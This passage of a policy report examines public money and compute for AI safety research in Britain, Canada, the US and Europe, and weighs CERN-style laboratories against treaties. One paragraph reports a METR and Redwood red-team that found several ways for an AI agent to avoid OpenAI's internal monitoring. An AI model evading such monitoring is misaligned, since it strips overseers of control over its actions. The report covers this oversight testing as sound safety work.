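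Everyone else applies for time, which is free. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, describes an entry-level route for researchers in universities, companies and other organisations in *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. A successful project gets up to 10,000 chip-hours over three months, the equivalent of five chips running almost nonstop. That is enough to try out a method on a small model. In November 2025, the UK government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025) offered larger awards of 200,000 or a million chip-hours. A million chip-hours would take the whole of Isambard-AI, the AIRR's main machine, a little over a week to provide. But the call was for AI-driven scientific discovery and five fields such as materials science and medical research, not for AI safety.

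The machines arrived slowly and are small by industry standards. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a minister's answer about them. In July 2024 Isambard-AI was still under construction, and early users of Dawn, the other machine, had about 400 chips. A year later the two machines had about 5,448 Nvidia chips and 1,024 Intel chips between them, and they still did in April 2026. The 200,000 superchips ICFG wanted would have contained 400,000 AI chips, about 60 times as many, and most of them would have been faster. If Britain meets its target for 2030, the AIRR will have roughly a tenth of the computing power that ICFG wanted by 2026.

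In its April 2024 budget, Canada announced C$2 billion over five years for computing power. That December the government divided it into up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers, up to C$700 million to help companies and universities build data centres, and up to C$300 million to help smaller businesses buy computing time. No share was reserved for safety research. In its November 2025 budget the government assigned C$925.6 million over five years to a large public AI computing system. Most of this was money it had already set aside, so adding it to the C$2 billion would count much of it twice.

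These schemes help safety researchers who have good ideas but lack computing power. They are less help to researchers who want to study the most capable models, because free computing power does not include access to the companies' model weights.

### Money for safety research itself

Governments gave much less to bodies whose main job is AI safety. In 2023, Britain provided an initial £100 million for a taskforce on frontier AI, which became the AI Safety Institute. Later figures are yearly, which makes them easier to compare. DSIT (2025) gave the institute £66 million for the financial year 2025–26 and planned £60 million for each of the next four years, or £240 million in all, to "maintain current operations". At 2% inflation, the last £60 million budget would be worth about £55 million in 2025–26 prices.

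The institute's £66 million is about a fifteenth of the DeepMind budget that Blair and Hague had in mind for Sentinel. ICFG's plan allowed about €1.8 billion a year for staff and general operations, more than twenty times the institute's budget. This is a fairer comparison than one with ICFG's whole plan, because the institute gets some of its compute through the AIRR and does not have to build data centres.

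Elsewhere the sums were smaller. The American AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, began with $10 million for 2024. Canada's institute received C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year. The five-year total was 2.5% of what the same budget promised for compute.

Some of the British money goes to outside researchers. In March 2025, according to DSIT, the institute opened a Challenge Fund to researchers and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world, giving priority to work that would not happen without its support. The fund had £5 million and made grants of up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, which is enough for 25 grants of the maximum size. A grant of that size would support one or two researchers for a year, but it is less than half of the €500,000 a year that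 ICFG's plan allows for each of its 3,000 people.

The British government increased the AI Security Institute's funding considerably in October 2026. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) describes more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms, but most of that is not for AI safety research. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists £165 million for biosecurity, including a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and £130 million for two programmes that will use AI to defend computer networks. These may well make the country safer from people who misuse AI. The institute gets an additional £120 million. If it spends this evenly over the three financial years to March 2030, its budget will rise from £60 million a year to about £100 million, a tenth of Sentinel's reference figure.

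The same figures show roughly how far Britain is from meeting the one-third demand. UKRI has committed £1.6 billion directly to AI for 2026 to 2030, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. The £240 million originally planned for the institute over the same years would make safety's share about 13% of the combined total, and the extra £120 million would raise it to about 18%. Some of UKRI's money will probably go to safety too, which would raise the share, while counting AI projects in the rest of UKRI's budget would lower it. On these figures, Britain would have to spend a little over £650 million on safety in four years to reach a third, about £290 million more than it has given the institute.

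## What are the objections, and do they hold?

Many people who worry about AI doubt that a bigger public programme would do any good. Some think a public laboratory would be too far removed from AI companies to learn much. Others expect it to become another effort to build powerful AI, or would rather have governments work on enforceable limits. People also disagree about whether CERN and the Manhattan Project are useful models for AI.

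### Too far from the companies

Ho and colleagues worry that an international project would draw safety researchers away from frontier companies, where their expertise matters most. Researchers inside a company can see how it trains its models, study unreleased ones and warn colleagues before they make a bad decision. Elliot Jones, in his essay for Chatham House, adds that outsiders would learn of problems late even if companies published everything, because publication always takes time. He also thinks that a laboratory that is always behind would have trouble recruiting.

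The joint appointments that Ho and colleagues suggest would help with recruitment, but the researchers would still owe their companies confidentiality, so they might not be free to share the knowledge that makes them valuable. Ho and colleagues also expect the problem to shrink if safety work becomes a separate profession from building models.

The project could draw researchers away from safety work at companies, so its net effect on safety research depends on where its staff would otherwise have worked. Suppose a safety researcher at a company does one unit of useful work a year, while a researcher at the public laboratory does *d* units. If a fraction *f* of the laboratory's staff would otherwise have done safety work at a company, each post adds *d* − *f* units on average. If *d* is one half, the laboratory adds more safety work than it displaces as long as *f* is below one half. Nobody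 has measured either number. Recruiting from outside the field would lower *f*, and *d* could be higher than it looks because every company could use the laboratory's results.

Access to models is the harder problem. Ho and colleagues note that a dishonest participant could copy a model's weights, train an imitation on its answers, or learn enough about its design to rebuild it. Any of these could ruin a company's lead and spread a dangerous system. They propose restricting membership, keeping information in separate compartments, giving researchers only the access their work requires, and reviewing results internally. These measures conflict with the broad membership that Ho and colleagues want in the long run, since a company will probably share less as more countries join.

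In 2024 Jones noted that the leading companies had promised access to selected researchers, but he thought it unclear how much these promises would mean without legal requirements. By 2026 some outsiders had much more access than customers did. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), published by the independent evaluation group METR, describes a three-week test of the system that OpenAI uses to watch its own AI agents. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also learned that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a form of training by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors those runs for its most capable models. METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report that month. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's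 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Companies do, therefore, sometimes let outsiders in. The OpenAI case also counts against the idea that safety researchers must work at a company to be useful, because the visitors found weaknesses that the company's own staff had not fixed. But OpenAI chose to admit them, and three weeks is long enough to test a monitoring system but too short for basic research on a new model's weights, which would take years. A public laboratory that relied on companies' goodwill could lose its access whenever its findings embarrassed them.

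The objection is therefore a good argument for giving the laboratory legal powers, as Hammond wanted. Jones points to aerospace, where companies must share information to meet safety requirements. A laboratory with access to several companies' models could also compare them, which no single company can do.

### A safety project could become a race

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Eighteen months earlier, Hammond had used the same comparison for a project to solve safety problems. Nolan (2025) reports in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’* that by March 2025 Chris Wright, the American energy secretary, was saying that the country was "at the start of a new Manhattan Project" and would win the global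 AI race.

Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, called the commission's plan a "suicide race". He argued that an AI better than people at general thinking would also be better at AI research, so it could improve itself very quickly, and that nobody knows how to control such a system. Countries in a race would have no time to learn how, and they would have strong reasons to hand more decisions to the AI. He considered loss of control almost inevitable. Nobody has shown that, but a serious chance of it would be enough for his argument. Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, which has its own plan for a single international facility, so he was objecting to the race rather than to putting the work in one place.

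Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a different objection in March 2025, which would apply even if AGI were easy to control. They argued that rival states would sabotage a country's project before it could give that country lasting dominance. The threat of sabotage would deter every country from trying, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear attack. They called this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", and wanted research spread across governments, companies and universities.

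Their objection also applies to a national safety project like Hammond's. Chinese officials could not tell whether the American government was training very large models to study them or to use them. An international project that admitted inspectors would lessen this problem, but its models would be harder to keep secret.

As of late 2026, the American government had not set up a state AGI laboratory in response to the commission's recommendation. Wright's Department of Energy has instead been running the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific research and aims to double the pace of discovery within a decade. The mission is not a race to AGI or a safety programme. Agarwal reports in *Many AAU Institutions Among DOE’s First Genesis Awards for AI Driven Science* that its first round included 278 projects.

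In Europe the CERN comparison came to be used for industrial policy. In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources, "similar to the approach taken with CERN", as The Next Web (2024) reported. In February 2025 she told a summit in Paris that she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI. The European Commission then applied the comparison to its "gigafactories", which are large computing centres, and to AI for Science, which is mostly a series of research grants. The EU opened its call for seven gigafactories in July 2026, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). In October the Commission added a scheme for companies and foundations to give scientists computing time, software and access to models. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*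 (2026) lists Nvidia and Google DeepMind among the first contributors.

Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens complained in Science|Business that the Commission had taken over a popular name without creating anything like CERN. They lead the board of CAIRNE, the confederation of laboratories formerly known as CLAIRE, which attributes CERN's success to six features:

1. A treaty between governments established it.
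2. It is independent of companies, single countries and bodies such as the Commission, and takes only public money.
3. Each member country appoints both a scientist and a political delegate to its governing body.
4. Its funding is large, stable and long-term.
5. Its people and equipment are in one place.
6. Scientists come from all over Europe and later take what they have learned home.

Seven gigafactories in different places lack the fifth feature, and a few years of grants lack the fourth, so Hoos and Irgens are right about the structure. But none of the six features concerns safety, and they mainly want a real CERN for AI to give Europe technological independence. Von der Leyen's 2024 promise was also about pooling resources. The European case is therefore weak evidence that safety projects turn into industrial ones, because the Commission's version was never mainly a safety project.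 It is better evidence that when a plan combines trustworthy AI with European competitiveness, as that of Petropoulos and colleagues does, politicians can fund the work on competitiveness without funding the work on trustworthy AI.

The newest European project, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), looks more like a laboratory. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the Commission on 2 December 2026. According to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), it will combine public computing capacity with private investment. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes a non-profit laboratory with €800 million in private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and says that work should begin in the second quarter of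 2027. If that total includes the €800 million, companies will provide up to four fifths of the money, whereas CAIRNE wants no company funding. The laboratory will work on frontier models so that Europe depends less on American and Chinese suppliers. Emmanuel Macron said at the close of the Paris conference that he was convinced Europeans "can win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*.

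Brundage and others reply that a single project would be easier to make safe than several competing ones. Suppose, for example, that five developers each have a 5% chance of causing a disaster over some period, and that these risks are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If the five merge and the new project is as careful as each of them was, the chance falls to 5%. Merging would reduce the risk even if the new project were four times as dangerous as any one company. But if a government adds a sixth developer and the other five carry on, the chance rises to about 26%. The real risks are not independent, because companies copy one another's methods, so merging would reduce the risk by less than this calculation suggests.

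Security is another argument for government involvement. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights. She takes no side on whether to centralise, and warns that a careless central project could do more damage than the present arrangement. Her proposed safeguards include a board of technical experts, created by Congress, that could block new training runs, and an emergency pause that technical staff as well as leaders could trigger. The project would also keep the option of abandoning rapid AGI development. These are sensible precautions, but a government that had started the project to beat China would be reluctant to let a board stop it.

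The case for a single project depends on rival developers stopping, and no government has tried to make them stop, so EFAI will be an additional developer. On the arithmetic above, it would need to produce enough useful safety research to offset the risk it adds, but its founders have presented it mainly as a way to catch up.

### Enforcement before research

Campaigners for an international treaty think a laboratory is the wrong thing to ask for. They want governments to agree on "red lines" that no AI developer may cross, and then set up an inspection body modelled on the IAEA. They argue that each version of a CERN for AI has a different flaw. A pause followed by a merger of the leading companies would make people safer, but it is very unlikely to happen. Politicians are willing to fund a new public laboratory, but it would stay two or three generations of models behind. A centre that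 only did safety research would have no power to make companies act on its findings. The campaigners also argue that work on a laboratory would take time away from the treaty.

They also think red lines already have political momentum. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies agreed to define the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. Li Qiang, the Chinese premier, has spoken of a red line that AI development must not cross, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all called for some form of international oversight.

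This argument assumes that the main obstacle to safety is a lack of enforcement and political will, not a lack of knowledge. It also assumes that catastrophe could be only months or a few years away, too soon for a new laboratory to help. Anyone who thinks controlling advanced AI is an unsolved scientific problem will reject the first assumption, because a treaty can forbid a dangerous system without providing the knowledge to build a safe one.

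The campaigners cite history to argue that political agreement should come first and that institutions and technical details should follow. The EU passed its AI Act before settling all the technical thresholds, and governments tightened the ozone treaties step by step as experts reported. But scientists had warned about the ozone layer for more than a decade before governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. In the nuclear case, the institution came first. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which made IAEA inspections a general obligation, opened for signature only in 1968.

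Frazier, in a paper for the American publication Lawfare, sees research and regulation as a cycle. Research into risks leads to recommendations, and regulators put these into practice and then pay for more research into whatever remains unclear. He argues that an international body is the best place for the initial research into risks.

Enforcing a red line requires some safety research, and how much depends on where governments draw the line. Inspectors could begin to enforce a limit on computing power with existing methods, by checking large data centres. A ban on models that can help somebody make a biological weapon is much harder to enforce, because it requires a test that can show a model lacks the ability. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues warned that the tests of the time could not reliably do this. It is also difficult to check what other countries are doing. Ho and colleagues note that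 negotiations over verification were hard for chemical weapons and failed for biological ones. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a separate project to develop ways of verifying an AI agreement, including controls built into chips.

Two events in November 2026 give an idea of what governments were willing to do. On 9 November six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (The Next Web, 2026) describes promises of outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign. Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year (*UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*,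 Al Jazeera, 2026). Neither article mentions money for joint research.

The campaigners are right that political will is scarce, but it is scarce for research as well as for enforcement. The claim that laboratories distract governments from agreements has less support. France signed the Paris Call and helped to launch EFAI within four weeks. Both were fairly easy for France, since the Paris Call set no common limits and EFAI promised to make Europe more competitive.

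### What the comparisons leave out

CERN has no commercial rivals and little to keep secret. In *CERN to CERN for AI Mechanism Mapping*, Darryl Wright (2023) examined whether what works for particle physics would also work for AI. The paper was a four-week course project, but its method, mechanism mapping, is useful. It involves listing each step by which an institution succeeded in one setting, identifying the conditions each step relied on, and checking whether those conditions hold in the new setting. Wright warned that the CERN comparison could make people wrongly think they know how to build an international organisation for AI.

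Applied to the main proposals, the method gives roughly this result:

| How CERN succeeds | What this relies on | Does it hold for a laboratory that studies models? | Does it hold for one that builds frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments pool money for a machine | Nobody else has a comparable machine | Partly: it needs less compute, but companies have the models | No: companies have larger machines and keep replacing them |
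| Scientists come to use the machine | They cannot do the work elsewhere | Partly: some academics have no other access | Mostly not: companies offer the same work |
| Scientists publish their results | The results give little advantage to companies or armies | Mostly, apart from secret tests and company data | No: publishing the weights gives the model away |
| Members wait years for results | The subject does not change in the meantime | Partly: some methods may not work on newer models | No: the model would be out of date |

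The comparison with CERN suits a laboratory that studies models better than one that builds them, but politicians have mostly used it for projects closer to a laboratory that builds them.

CERN could be open partly because its founders gave it no test reactors, so its members could share their work without helping one another build bombs. According to CERN's *Echo calling*, the founders' first principle was that scientists of all nations should be welcome, whatever their system of government. Seifert says that Edoardo Amaldi, the Italian physicist who did much of the work of founding CERN, turned down a professorship in Chicago in 1946 because the secrecy there shocked him. AI researchers cannot separate civilian from military work so easily, because the same general-purpose model can serve both. Politics has limited even CERN's openness, as when its council suspended Russia's observer status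 in March 2022.

AI may also advance too quickly for a project that takes as long to found as CERN did, which was about four years. If investment in training the best models keeps tripling every year, it will grow 81-fold in that time. Jones replies that a data centre can be expanded much faster than a particle collider, because its owners can keep adding chips. Faster construction wouldn't shorten the negotiations between countries, which is a reason to start with only a few of them, as Britain would have done with Sentinel.

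The Manhattan Project is a poor comparison for a different reason. Its leaders had one product to make and good grounds for thinking it possible, since a British committee had concluded in 1941 that a uranium bomb was feasible. The test in New Mexico then showed that their design worked. Safety researchers don't have similar grounds for confidence. Anthropic, quoted by Hastings-Woodhouse, has said that the difficulty of making advanced AI safe could lie "anywhere on the spectrum from very easy to impossible". No single test can show that a model is safe in every situation, and each new model must be assessed again. A crash programme could still do the parts that are closer to engineering, such as building secure data centres. For problems that nobody yet knows how to approach, ICFG's idea of pursuing several lines of research at once makes more sense.

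Some risks appear only when people put an AI system to a particular use, so both kinds of institution would miss them. Jones gives this as a reason not to expect too much from a central laboratory, however good its scientists are. He suggests that the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets safety standards for air travel, may be a better model for some of the work.
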